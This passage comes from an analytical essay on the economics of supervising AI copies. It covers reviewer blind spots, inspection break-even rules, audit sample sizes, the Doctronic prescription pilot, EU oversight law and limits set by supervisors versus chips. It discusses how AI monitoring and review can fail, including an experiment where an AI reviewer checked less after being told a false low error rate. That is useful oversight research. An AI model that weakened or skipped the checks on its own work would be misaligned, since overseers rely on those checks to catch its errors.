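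More reviewers with the same blind spots hardly help. If e is the worker's error rate, b the share of its errors that are blind spots, m the chance that a reviewer misses any other error, and n the number of reviewers, the share of work with an escaped error is

e × (b + (1 − b) × mⁿ)

| AI reviewers | Errors escape independently | Half the errors are shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 6% |
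| 2 | 0.4% | 5.2% |
| 3 | 0.08% | 5.04% |

With shared blind spots, the rate can't fall below 5%, however many chips the firm uses for reviewing. A human reviewer who catches half the errors of every kind would also leave 5% when working alone. One AI reviewer is nearly as good and costs much less, which supports Monperrus. But adding the person after the AI reviewer lowers the rate from 6% to 3%, while a second AI reviewer lowers it only to 5.2%.

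The first AI reviewer saves the person little reading, though. Out of 1,000 pieces of work, it rejects 40 and passes 960, and the person has to read all 960 to find half of the 60 errors in them. AI review saves human time only if the firm is willing to use some of the passed work without anyone reading it.

The share of one half is invented, and the true share probably differs between tasks and pairs of models. A firm could easily underestimate it by testing its AI reviewer with planted errors that lie outside the blind spots. It would then measure a miss rate of 20% when the real rate is 60%.

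### An AI reviewer with access to the facts

A reviewer can avoid some blind spots by checking the work against a source instead of relying on what the model learned in training. Lijo tested this with short financial briefs. Each contained nine figures about three companies, taken from accounts filed after the models were trained. Some drafts had one planted error, such as a number from the wrong quarter or two swapped digits. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, had a tool that showed one line of a company's accounts at a time, so it could check all nine figures with nine lookups.

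The reviewer caught none of the planted errors without lookups, 32% with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The easiest error to catch was a figure that belonged to another company, perhaps because it appeared twice in the brief. The reviewer caught it 89% of the time across the runs with at least one lookup, compared with between 44% and 67% for the other kinds of error.

Lijo then let the reviewer decide how much to check, telling it to count each lookup as a loss of three minutes and each error that reached the client as a loss of ten hours. Of the 40 drafts, 12 (30%) had an error. When the reviewer knew this rate, it checked thoroughly and no errors reached the client. When Lijo told it that only 3% of drafts had errors, a tenth of the true rate, it made about seven fewer lookups per brief and missed nine of the twelve errors, so 22.5% of the briefs reached the client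 with a wrong figure.

Whenever the reviewer looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, it corrected the figure. Every error it missed was in a line it had not looked up, so it had not become worse at recognising errors. Leaving lines unchecked made sense given the 3% error rate it had been told. Checking all nine lines would take 27 minutes, while a 3% chance of losing ten hours is an expected loss of 18 minutes. The true rate was 30%, which made the expected loss 180 minutes.

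In another set of runs, Lijo told the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified, but this barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing, and 17.5% of the briefs still went out with an error. Leaving the number out may work better, since in a separate part of the study the reviewer received no information about the drafter and checked every line of all 20 drafts.

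The experiment tested one reviewer model, on errors that Lijo had invented and facts that a single lookup could settle. It is little evidence about work that can't be checked against a record, like a brief that omits the company's most important risk. But it shows that an AI reviewer's reliability depends partly on a number that somebody at the firm has to get right, so a manager who overestimates the AI workers can weaken the checks on them without changing any model.

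### What is left for people

Every machine check needs a person to specify what counts as good work, whether as a theorem, a set of tests, a strategy for a puzzle or instructions for a reviewer. How much this limits the number of AI copies depends on how often the task changes. A firm that processes a million similar invoices can write its rules once, and adding copies then takes hardly any more human time. A firm that drafts a thousand different contracts has to find out what each client wants. Copies could ask some of the questions, but clients would still have to spend time answering them.

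People also judge qualities that nobody has written down. METR's maintainers rejected many working changes because the code did not suit the project. Some of their reasons could become instructions for the next attempt, but other reasons depend on information the AI worker doesn't have, such as a plan to replace that part of the program next month. Reasonable people also disagree about these judgments, as they did on a third of the human changes, so a machine check could at best reproduce one group's preferences.

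Finally, someone has to audit the checkers. Jarmak recommends asking whether a check ran, whether it ran on the version of the work that the firm is about to use, and whether it can tell good work from bad. To answer the last question, a person can inspect a random sample of the work that passed. If 5% of a sample of 400 are wrong, the true error rate is probably between 3% and 7.5%, whether the machines passed ten thousand pieces or ten million. At 15 minutes each, the sample takes 100 hours to inspect. That is a lot for a small firm, but the hours do not grow with the number of AI copies, as they would if people read everything. The firm has to repeat the audit when it changes the model or the kind of work.

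## When it pays to leave AI work unchecked

The sixth premise is that using the copies' work unchecked is not worthwhile. Where that is false, a firm can run as many copies as its chips allow, however few supervisors it has. Factories face a similar choice about whether to inspect the parts they buy, and quality engineers have a simple rule for making it.

### Deming's all-or-none rule

The rule comes from *Out of the Crisis* (1986) by W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who helped to shape modern quality control. Suppose a factory fits a rubber seal into each pump it makes. Inspecting a seal costs 50 cents, and taking a finished pump apart to replace a bad seal costs $50. If e is the share of bad seals, k the cost of one inspection and c the cost of one bad seal that gets through, the factory should inspect every seal if

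e > k / c

and otherwise none. The threshold here is 1%. If 2% of the seals are bad, inspecting 1,000 of them costs $500, while inspecting none leads to $1,000 of repairs. Inspecting half costs $750 in total. If only 0.5% are bad, the costs are $500 for inspecting all, $250 for none and $375 for half. Inspecting some of the seals always costs an amount between the two extremes, so it is never the cheapest choice.

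According to SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material*, a guide for quality engineers, the rule covers a single part and assumes that the factory tests every finished product before shipping it and that a bad part always makes the product fail that test. The calculation also needs a steady, known defect rate and inspectors who miss nothing.

The assumption about the final test is the hardest to meet with AI work. Every bad seal shows up inside the factory, where the repair has a known price and the engineers can count the failures. A bad clause in a contract may not show up until years later, in a lawsuit against the client. A firm that stops checking the contracts its copies write therefore doesn't know c and, after a while, no longer knows e.

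The rule also treats all items alike. If a firm can tell risky work from safe work, as it could with the model that failed only on foreign-currency claims, it should apply the rule to each group separately.

### Three ways to do a professional task

GDPval's costs allow the same comparison for office work. On average a professional's work cost $361 per task and a review cost $86, and from the cost ratio that Patwardhan and colleagues report, GPT-5's computing bill was about 76 cents. A firm can give the task to a person, have a person review the AI's work, or use the AI's work unchecked. Suppose that reviewers catch every error, that a person redoes each failed task from scratch, and that people make no mistakes of their own. The expected costs in dollars are then

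person alone: 361

AI with review: 0.76 + 86 + 361e

AI alone: 0.76 + c × e

where e is the AI's error rate and c the cost of an escaped error. With a 10% error rate, AI with review costs about $123. AI alone is cheaper only if

c < 361 + 86/e

which comes to about $1,220. The computing bill is the same in both cases and cancels out, so cheaper chips do not affect whether review is worthwhile.

| Error rate | Cost of an escaped error | Person alone | AI with review | AI alone |
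|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1,000 | $361 | $123 | $101 |
| 10% | $10,000 | $361 | $123 | $1,001 |
| 1% | $1,000 | $361 | $90 | $11 |
| 1% | $10,000 | $361 | $90 | $101 |

At an error rate of 1%, AI alone is the cheapest choice until an uncaught error costs about $8,960. When uncaught errors cost more, the error rate has to fall more than proportionally before the firm can stop reviewing, because review also gets cheaper when there are fewer failures to redo. If the cost of an uncaught error rises from $1,220 to $12,200, the error rate has to fall from 10% to about 0.7%.

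GPT-5.5's work was worse than the professional's in about 15% of GDPval comparisons. If a firm counts all of those as errors, it should leave the model's work unchecked only where the average uncaught error costs less than about $930. An internal summary might meet that condition, but a tax return surely would not.

Real reviewers miss errors, which makes review less valuable. If they catch only half, the error cost at which review breaks even rises from $1,220 to about $2,080 at a 10% error rate, which favours leaving work unchecked when the stakes are moderate. When an escaped error costs $10,000, AI work with this kind of review costs about $605 per task. It is then cheaper for the firm to go back to having a person do the work, if that person gets it badly wrong less than about 2.4% of the time.

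The $86 is only a wage, so it understates the cost of review when reviewers are scarce. If each review delays other work worth $300, then at a 10% error rate, review is worthwhile only when an escaped error costs more than about $3,360. A shortage of supervisors therefore weakens the sixth premise, because it makes leaving work unchecked worthwhile more often.

### How long to check

A reviewer can also check quickly or slowly. Lijo models this by treating checking as a search for an error that may or may not be there. The symbols are:

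- q, the chance that a draft contains an error
- V, the minutes the reviewer spends checking
- κ (kappa), the average time it takes to find an error that is there
- R, the minutes it takes to repair an error the reviewer finds (not the review time, as in the earlier formulas)
- c, the minutes it costs to deal with an error that escapes

If there is an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

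1 − e^(−V/κ)

where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. With κ = 5, five minutes of checking finds an error 63% of the time, ten minutes 86% and fifteen minutes 95%. Each further minute helps less than the one before.

The reviewer should continue as long as another minute of checking saves more than a minute later. Finding an error saves c − R minutes. At the start, a minute of checking finds one with a chance of about q/κ, so it is worth starting only if q(c − R)/κ is greater than 1. The break-even error rate is therefore

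q* = κ / (c − R)

This is Deming's threshold with checking time in place of the inspection fee. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 and an escaped error costs 600, or ten hours. The break-even rate is 5/590, or about 0.85%. Above it, the best checking time is

V = κ ln(q / q*)

| Error rate of the drafts | Best checking time | Share of drafts with an escaped error |
|---|---|---|
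| 50% | 20.4 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0.5% |

Checking time falls with the logarithm of the error rate. As long as checking remains worthwhile, cutting the error rate to a tenth saves κ × ln 10 minutes (about 2.3κ), which is 11.5 minutes here. If the stakes are high enough, going from 90% to 99% accuracy therefore saves as much time as going from 99% to 99.9%.

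A better model does not make the finished work more accurate until it passes the break-even point, because a sensible reviewer responds by checking less and the share of escaped errors stays at 0.85%. To reduce that share, the firm has to make errors easier to find, for instance by having copies cite their sources. Halving κ this way would roughly halve the number of errors that escape.

The model assumes that a draft has at most one serious error, that repairs always work and that the reviewer reads the whole draft for the planned time. The exact formulas also depend on the shape of the search curve, and the logarithmic rule failed when Lijo tried other curves.

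His experiment with an AI reviewer supports the general idea but not the gradual decline. With a full check counted as 27 minutes and an escaped error as 600, Deming's threshold was an error rate of 4.5%. When the reviewer knew the true error rate, in 96% of its reviews it looked up either all nine figures in the brief or none. It checked nothing in three quarters of reviews at an error rate of 2%, everything in 54% at 5%, and everything in every review at 10% or more. This pattern is much closer to Deming's rule than to Lijo's curve, but nobody has yet run the same test on people.

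### Why too much trust looks efficient

Suppose the drafts in the example have errors 10% of the time, but the reviewer believes the rate is 1%. He checks each draft for less than a minute instead of 12.3 minutes. The firm records a saving of about 12 minutes per draft, including the repairs he no longer makes, but the share of drafts with an escaped error rises from 0.85% to 8.5%. Each escaped error takes up 600 minutes, so the additional errors add about 46 minutes per draft, and the firm has a net loss of 33.5 minutes. If another department or the client loses that time, the reviewer's manager may see only the saving.

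In general, a reviewer who thinks the model is m times as reliable as it is loses

κ(m − 1 − ln m)

minutes per draft, provided that the drafts are bad enough for him to check them at all. Too little trust is much cheaper. A reviewer who overestimates the error rate by a factor of ten wastes only about seven minutes per draft. This conclusion is sturdier than the exact formulas, because under any search curve, someone who expects fewer errors checks less or at best equally long.

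The consultants who used GPT-4 on a task that did not suit it may have made this mistake. They finished 7 to 11 minutes sooner than colleagues without AI but were more often wrong. Lijo calculates the time saved per additional error and finds that using GPT-4 was worthwhile only if a wrong answer took less than about 48 minutes to catch and undo. Wrong strategic advice to a client almost certainly takes longer. It is unclear from the data whether the consultants trusted the model too much, though, since they might also have checked very little because they had little at stake in the experiment.

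### Showing that the error rate is low enough

A firm can stop checking only if it knows that the error rate is below the break-even point, and a benchmark score for other tasks can't establish that. The firm has to audit a sample of its own copies' work. If k randomly chosen drafts turn out to be free of errors, the firm can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below

1 − 0.05^(1/k)

which is roughly 3/k. To show that the rate is below 0.85%, Lijo calculates, takes 352 audits without a single error. If an auditor wants a 99% chance of finding any error that is there, each audit takes 23 minutes under his model, or 135 hours in total. One error among the 352 would raise the requirement to about 560 audits.

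A model whose error rate is only slightly below break-even will usually fail this test. If its true error rate is 0.5%, it has a 17% chance of getting through 352 audits without an error. Even at 0.1%, the chance is only 70%. Firms that rely on this test will therefore keep checking some work they could safely leave unchecked.

When each error costs little, a few clean audits are enough to justify leaving work unchecked. In Lijo's experiment, a small model wrote 140 financial briefs without an error, which puts its error rate below about 2.1%. The break-even rate was 4.5%, and 67 clean audits would have been enough to show that the model was below it. The evidence is weaker than 140 independent audits would be, because the briefs drew on just 20 sets of company accounts. In one comparison, an AI reviewer checked every line of 20 of these briefs and found nothing to correct. The small model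 and reviewer together cost 2.2 times as much as having a larger model write the briefs alone, and took 3.2 times as long. Lijo could know that the review was a waste of money only because he had checked the briefs.

Audits remain useful after a firm stops checking every piece of work, because a small sample can reveal that the error rate has changed, for example after a model update. Deming's rule that checking a tenth of the work never pays applies when the error rate is known and steady.

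### Qualifying an agent together with its reviewers

Many firms will want to check some cases and not others, depending on how confident the AI is. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework, Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment (READY), for testing such an arrangement as a whole, including the agent, the rule for escalating cases and the people who handle the escalated cases.

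They tried it on 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each of 16 AI systems gave a verdict and stated its confidence. The procedure for each system was:

1. Choose a target, such as correct verdicts in 76% of all cases.
2. On half of the cases, find the confidence threshold that sends the fewest verdicts to a person while beating the target by five percentage points.
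3. Fix that threshold and apply it to the other half.
4. Approve the arrangement only if the lower end of a 95% confidence bound on its success rate still meets the target.

The success rate combines the verdicts the firm accepts unchecked with those that go to a person. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, sent 29.6% of cases to reviewers, whom the researchers assumed to get 90% right. It was right on about 84% of the cases it kept, so the arrangement's overall success rate was

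0.704 × 0.84 + 0.296 × 0.90 ≈ 0.86

GPT-5.4 alone was about as accurate as Sonnet 5 alone (72.8% against 72.5%), but its confidence predicted its errors less well. It had to send 39.2% of cases to people to qualify, a third more than Sonnet 5. Gemini 3.1 Pro's confidence took only five values, and no threshold worked except sending every case to a person.

GLM-5.2 shows why the fourth step matters. It sent only 10.9% of cases to people, and its success rate on the second half was 76.2%, just above the target. But the lower bound on that rate was 72.5%, so it failed. Across all the targets tested, 95% of arrangements passed with the five-point margin in the second step, but only 46% would have passed without it.

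A target of 76% is low for medical work. For a target of 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of cases to people, which leaves little reason to use an agent. Much of this is because the reviewers are assumed to make mistakes. If they were always right, Sonnet 5 would have reached about 89% with the same 29.6% of cases reviewed. Chatrath and colleagues did not measure the reviewers' accuracy, so they also calculate the minimum share of reviewed cases that people must get right in each arrangement. It is 68% with Sonnet 5 and 89% with GPT-5.6 Luna. A hospital could use those figures to choose an agent that suits its staff.

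Approval applies only to the combination of model, tools and kind of case that the firm tested. If the firm changes any of these, it has to run the agent again. If it only learns that its reviewers are worse than it thought, it can recalculate from the existing records.

### Conditions that favour unchecked work

Leaving AI work unchecked saves money most easily when errors are inexpensive or reversible. Customer service has many such cases. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about 800 Canadian dollars because its website's chatbot had given the passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. Even if 10% of answers contained an error that expensive, review would have cost at least as much as it saved, based on GDPval's costs. A typical wrong answer about luggage costs far less. Software errors are often reversible because engineers can restore the previous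 version. That may be why the company that doubled its pull requests merged a third of its changes without a human reviewer and saw no jump in reversals.

Quick feedback limits the number of errors that build up. Suppose copies of an AI answer 200 refund requests a day, and an update makes them get 5% wrong. A firm that notices the next day has 10 cases to correct, and one that notices after three months has about 900. Customers will quickly report a refund that is too small, but hardly anyone complains about one that is too large, so the firm can't rely on complaints alone to find errors.

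It also helps if failures are easy to recognise, as when a Waymo car gets stuck, because the firm can then leave the rest of the work unchecked.

A firm with many similar tasks spends less time per task proving that the work is good enough. The 135 hours of audits in Lijo's example come to eight minutes per task for 1,000 tasks and five seconds per task for 100,000. A law firm that does a different kind of deal every month may never have 352 comparable contracts to audit.

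Finally, insurance can turn an occasional large loss into a regular expense. The health company Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions, has a malpractice policy that covers the AI (Fortune, 2026). Insurers can offer such policies cheaply if mistakes are independent, because total claims then stay close to the average each year. Copies of one model are a worse risk than the same number of doctors, because an update could introduce the same error about a drug into every copy and lead to many claims at once.

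### Prescription renewals in Utah

Doctronic's programme in Utah is a rare public example of a plan to move from reviewing all of an AI's work to reviewing almost none. Since January 2026, residents have been able to ask its chatbot to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The AI confirms the patient's identity and existing prescription, and asks about side effects, other medicines and changes in health. It then either approves a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It can't start a new treatment, change a dose or renew controlled substances.

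The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases of review. Doctors check the decisions for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives anything. For the next 1,000 patients, they check every decision afterwards. After that, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. If the first 250 decisions were all correct, we could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 1.2%. If all 1,250 were correct, that limit would fall to about 0.24%.

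In the first five months of Doctronic's prescription refill pilot in Utah, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved the renewal in 97% of cases. The remaining 3% are not necessarily errors. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the programme, reports no serious safety incidents. But the sample was small, and the doctors who judged the AI worked for Doctronic.

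If all of that 3% were errors, Deming's rule would give a rough threshold for when checking every renewal pays. Doctronic charges patients $39 for a video visit, and a check should cost less. Even at $39, checking every renewal would pay if the average error cost more than $1,300. An unnecessary month of a harmless drug costs very little, but a blood thinner can cause dangerous bleeding in a patient who has developed a stomach ulcer since the last prescription. The head of Utah's medical licensing board gave this example in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Setting the level of review for each drug makes more sense than setting one level for the whole programme, and the state has already moved in that direction by taking several drugs off the list, including one for irregular heartbeats.

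Seven months after the launch, doctors were still checking every renewal in advance. When they start checking only a tenth of the AI's approvals, their workload may fall by less than 90%, because the AI sends 28 of every 100 requests to a doctor instead of approving them. Reviewing a tenth of the other 72 adds about seven, so doctors would still handle 35 of every 100 requests, and each could cover a little under three times as many patients as now. Doctors called 31% of the escalations overly cautious. If Doctronic could avoid all of those without approving anything it shouldn't, each doctor could cover closer to four times as many patients. Its co-founder hopes that handing over routine work will eventually let doctors manage thousands more patients, but that would require far fewer escalations.

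### Rare disasters and losses to other people

A few disasters can make review worthwhile even when most errors are cheap. Suppose 10% of tasks fail. Under GDPval's costs, review then pays for itself once the average uncaught error costs more than $1,220. If 3% of the failures are catastrophic, the share experts found for GPT-5, and the rest cost $500 each, the average exceeds $1,220 when a catastrophe costs more than about $24,500. If a catastrophe costs $100,000, the average is nearly $3,500 and the firm should review everything, although almost all of the errors it catches will be minor.

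Audits are little help with rare catastrophes, because showing that they happen in fewer than one task in 100,000 would take about 300,000 audits without one. A firm would do better to limit what a copy can do, as Utah does by excluding controlled substances. Chatrath and colleagues also allow a firm to add a limit on its worst losses, for example by requiring that the average loss in the worst 1% of cases stay below a fixed sum, however good the overall average is. That makes sense for a firm that a single disaster could bankrupt, since savings from the other 99% of cases wouldn't help it after that.

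The calculation also changes when others bear part of the loss. Suppose an escaped error costs $2,000, but only half of that falls on the firm. At a 10% error rate, the firm's $1,000 share is below the $1,220 threshold, so it stops reviewing. It saves about $22 per task, while its customers lose an average of $100. Counting the costs to both, review would have been about $78 cheaper per task. This is why Catalini and colleagues expect firms to release more unchecked work than is good for society.

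Liability can correct this by making the firm pay. The Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that it was not responsible for what its chatbot told the passenger. Utah's agreement leaves patients free to sue Doctronic and requires the company to cover claims against the state agencies involved. But liability works only if the victim notices the error and can prove where it came from, and the company has enough money to pay. A patient whose condition slowly worsens on an unsuitable drug may never connect the decline with an automated renewal.

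### Laws that require a person

A low error rate is not enough to justify leaving AI work unchecked where the law requires a person to decide. State and federal laws in the United States reserve prescribing for licensed professionals, so Doctronic needed a waiver before its AI could approve renewals alone. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) explains that the state agreed not to enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct as long as the company keeps to the contract. Either side can end the agreement at any time. Eleven members of the medical licensing board have asked the state to halt the programme. If they succeeded, every renewal would need a doctor again, however accurate the AI had become.

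Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. High-risk systems include those listed in Annex III, such as systems that screen job applicants or assess borrowers, and those that form part of regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union amended the act in July 2026 through Regulation 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Article 14 will now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028. The European Union can also limit the duties for regulated products where existing product law protects people at least as well.

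Even then, Article 14 will not generally require a person to approve each result. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where two people usually have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For most other high-risk uses, supervisors must be able to understand the system, overrule it and stop it. One supervisor could do that for many copies of the system, so a European bank may have to employ people to oversee its lending software, but they may not have to read every application.

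## Whether supervisors or chips run out first

A firm that needs people to check its copies' work can calculate whether it will run out of supervisors or chips first. It needs five numbers:

- K, the number of copies its chips can run at once
- S, the number of supervisors on duty
- a, the number of tasks a copy finishes per hour
- f, the share of those tasks that go to a person
- v, the hours a person spends on each task they receive

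Each copy creates a × f × v hours of work for supervisors every hour, so

usable copies = the smaller of K and S / (a × f × v)

Suppose a firm has 50 supervisors and enough chips to run 1,000 copies of an AI. Each copy processes two invoices an hour and sends 10% of them to a supervisor, who spends 15 minutes on each. Each copy then takes up 2 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.05 of a supervisor's time, so the supervisors can handle 1,000 copies, as many as the chips can run. If the copies sent 20% of invoices to supervisors, the firm could use only 500 copies and half its chips would be idle. If they sent 5%, the supervisors could handle 2,000 copies and the firm would need more chips to run them.

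Queues get very long when supervisors are busy all the time, so the real limit is lower. If they can be busy only 80% of the time, the firm can use 800 copies.

### Why the number of copies is a poor measure

GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes per GDPval task, so a copy that worked without a break would finish 13.3 tasks an hour. A reviewer needed 109 minutes to check each one, so one copy would keep about 24 reviewers busy. The fan-out formula gave 1.04 copies per reviewer for the same task because it counts a copy as in use while it waits for its reviewer.

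An agent that works for eight hours on something a person can review in two needs a quarter of a reviewer, so one reviewer can support four copies. That is 97 times as many copies per reviewer as with GPT-5, but an hour of review covers almost the same amount of work. A GDPval task would take a professional 404 minutes, so an hour of review covers 3.7 hours of professional work. For the slower agent, an hour of review covers four hours of work if the agent works at a person's pace.

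Faster copies would not help either firm, so it is better to count finished tasks:

tasks per hour = the smaller of a × K and S / (f × v)

The copies' speed, a, affects only how much the chips can produce.

Measuring output also accounts for accuracy, which the number of usable copies does not reflect. Only 39% of GPT-5's outputs passed, so an hour of review yielded about 1.4 hours of acceptable professional work. If review took just as long at GPT-5.5's pass rate of 84.9%, an hour of it would yield 3.1 hours of acceptable work, although a reviewer could support no more copies than before.

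### How many copies the chips can run

In late 2025, chips were probably scarcer than people who could review the AI's work. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's chips could do the work of 7 million people. If reviewing work takes 0.27 times as long as a person would take to do it, as in GDPval, checking all of that work would have taken 1.9 million full-time reviewers, or about 2% of the estimated 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. At the top of Epoch AI's very wide interval, it would have taken 81 million reviewers.

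That could change by the end of 2027. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents could run on the chips produced from 2025 through 2027. Because a shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits chip production, Li and Bye convert projected memory shipments into a number of chips, then multiply by the number of agents each chip can run. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 to 171 million agents at a time with today's most capable models. Running day and night, they would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper open model.

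People work about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so if all 100 million American knowledge workers supervised AI in shifts, about 24 million would be on duty at any time. The average human time per task, including tasks that nobody looks at, is f × v. For copies that take eight hours per task, the table shows the value of f × v above which supervisors run out first and below which chips do.

| Copies the chips can run | 100 million supervisors | 10 million supervisors |
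|---|---|---|
| 33 million | 5.8 hours | 35 minutes |
| 171 million | 67 minutes | 6.7 minutes |
| 1.9 billion | 6 minutes | 36 seconds |

If people spent two hours reviewing each task, supervisors would run out first in every case except the one with the most supervisors and fewest copies. If copies sent only one task in ten to a person, the average review time would fall to 12 minutes per task, and chips would run out first in three of the six cases. Waymo's ratio of 17 to 23 moving cars per agent on duty corresponds to about 24 minutes of an agent's time per eight hours of driving, at which chips would also run out first in the same three cases.

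These comparisons are rough. Companies also need chips for training models and answering ordinary chat messages. If only a fifth of the chips ran agents, every threshold would be five times as high. The chips will serve customers worldwide, so professionals in other countries should count as possible supervisors. On the other hand, most knowledge workers have other work to do, and agents often work faster than people, so supervisors would have more to review per hour.

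National totals also hide shortages in particular fields. Suppose a firm has chips for 100 copies and enough supervisors for all of them: programmers who can supervise 80 and accountants who can supervise 20. If the firm has only enough programming work for 40 copies, it can use only 60 in total, because the idle programmers can't check tax returns. Chips can switch from code to tax returns in minutes, so a shortage of supervisors will usually appear in some fields long before it appears in the total.

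Too little demand or difficulty coordinating agents could also limit how many are used. Li and Bye calculate that using a fifth of the new chips for paying customers would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year at current prices. If AI companies' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, which could leave many agents without work. Epoch AI also reports an argument that millions of AI researchers might make limited progress because it is hard to divide up their work and combine the results. So if chips sit idle in 2027, the cause may not be a shortage of supervisors.

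### The model of Catalini, Hui and Wu

The thresholds take f and v as given. Catalini and colleagues model how firms decide which tasks to automate and which to check, based on two costs for each task:

cost to automate = complexity of the task / (computing power × knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback time / expert's experience

Knowledge includes public research and a firm's private data. Feedback time is how long it takes to learn whether the work was good, which ranges from milliseconds for some programming errors to years for a venture capital investment. Doubling computing power halves the cost to automate but doesn't change the cost to verify.

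A firm automates a task if the AI costs less than a human worker. It can afford to verify the result if checking costs less than the fixed maximum it would pay for safety. These two conditions divide tasks into four zones. The last column of the table shows an invented economy with 100 tasks.

| Zone | Cheap to automate | Affordable to verify | Possible example | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Industrial Zone | Yes | Yes | Matching invoices with orders | 40 |
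| Runaway Risk Zone | Yes | No | Choosing investments that take years to pay off | 30 |
| Human Artisan Zone | No | Yes | Repairing a leaking pipe | 20 |
| Pure Tacit Zone | No | No | Setting a company's strategy | 10 |

The verifiable share is the share of tasks in the Safe Industrial Zone, which is 40% here. The "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that are cheap to automate minus the share that people can afford to verify, or 70% − 60% = 10 percentage points. This is smaller than the 30% of tasks in the Runaway Risk Zone because the calculation also subtracts the 20% of tasks, like the pipe repair, that people can afford to verify but AI can't do cheaply.

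If computing became so cheap that AI could do all 100 tasks, the gap would widen to 40 points. But the verifiable share would also rise, from 40% to 60%, so cheaper computing increases both safe and risky automation.

Catalini and colleagues write that verification strictly caps the value of AI work, but their production function implies a weaker limit. It multiplies the amount of AI labour by the verifiable share, then combines the result with human steering, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. If verified AI labour and human steering have equal weight, a million times as much verified AI labour makes total effective labour a thousand times larger with no more human effort. With the elasticity of 0.25 that Demirer, Musolff and Yang estimated for software, the same increase would add only 26%. The verifiable share also measures which tasks people can afford to check, not how many hours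 reviewers have. For example, checking a contract may be affordable even if a reviewer has no time to check a thousand of them.

### Fewer juniors and more unverified work

The model also covers the future supply of reviewers. People gain experience by combining education with practice, and the stock of experience shrinks at a steady rate. Practice can be real work or simulation, but an unrealistic simulation counts for less. If AI takes over junior employees' work and nothing replaces that practice, the economy produces no new experience. A stock shrinking by 5% a year, for example, would halve in about 14 years.

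Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop". They cite a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. Most of the losses were in occupations where AI mainly replaces people's work instead of assisting it. This suggests that some young people are getting less practice, but it will take years to find out whether fewer of them become good reviewers.

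Experts also help train their replacements. When a lawyer corrects a contract drafted by an AI copy, the correction can become training data for the next model. Catalini and colleagues call this the "codifier's curse" because it erodes the value of the lawyer's expertise. But this training also relaxes the supervision limit, since a model that has learned from past corrections should need fewer new ones.

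In the model, firms use AI in the Runaway Risk Zone even though they can't afford to check it, because others bear part of the losses. The amount of harmful AI labour is

(1 − alignment) × (1 − verifiable share) × AI labour

where alignment runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the AI follows people's intentions. With 1,000 copies, a verifiable share of 40% and an alignment of 0.9, the harmful labour equals the work of 60 copies. The model subtracts this amount from the economy's capital one for one, without evidence that the damage would be that large.

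Using AI models as checkers would make verification cheap, but Catalini and colleagues assume that shared blind spots would make alignment decline much faster. The table lists which claims follow from their equations, which are assumptions, and which nobody has tested yet.

| Part of the argument | Status |
|---|---|
| The measurability gap widens as computing gets cheaper | Derived from the two cost formulas |
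| Experience declines if juniors stop practising | Derived from the formula for experience |
| More computing power does not make human checking cheaper | Assumed |
| Wages, the verification budget and the growth of computing power | Assumed |
| Shared blind spots greatly speed up the loss of alignment | Assumed |
| Fewer junior jobs now will mean too few reviewers later | Untested |
| Losses from unverified work will outgrow the gains | Untested |

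The paper supports its last claim with examples such as the 2010 Flash Crash, when automated trading helped drive buyers and sellers out of the US stock market within minutes, and the failure of Zillow's house-buying business after its pricing algorithm overvalued homes. These examples show that automated systems can hide large risks, but both markets survived.

The supervision claim depends most on the assumption that wages are fixed. A shortage of reviewers should raise their pay and attract more people to the work, but Catalini and colleagues do not solve for the size of either effect. They do note that higher pay could make checking more expensive even if experts work faster.

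They contrast their model with one by the economist Pascual Restrepo, in which AI eventually does every task that growth depends on and the economy then grows in line with computing power. The disagreement is largely about whether AI can take over checking. If it can, the shortage of supervisors is temporary.

### Cheaper computing and slower review

The number of copies that chips can run is growing quickly. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The capacity to run agents may be growing faster. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that this capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing power grew 2.6-fold. If the number of copies grew 4.6-fold a year and the number of supervisors stayed constant, the human time needed per copy would have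 to fall by 78% a year for supervisors to keep up.

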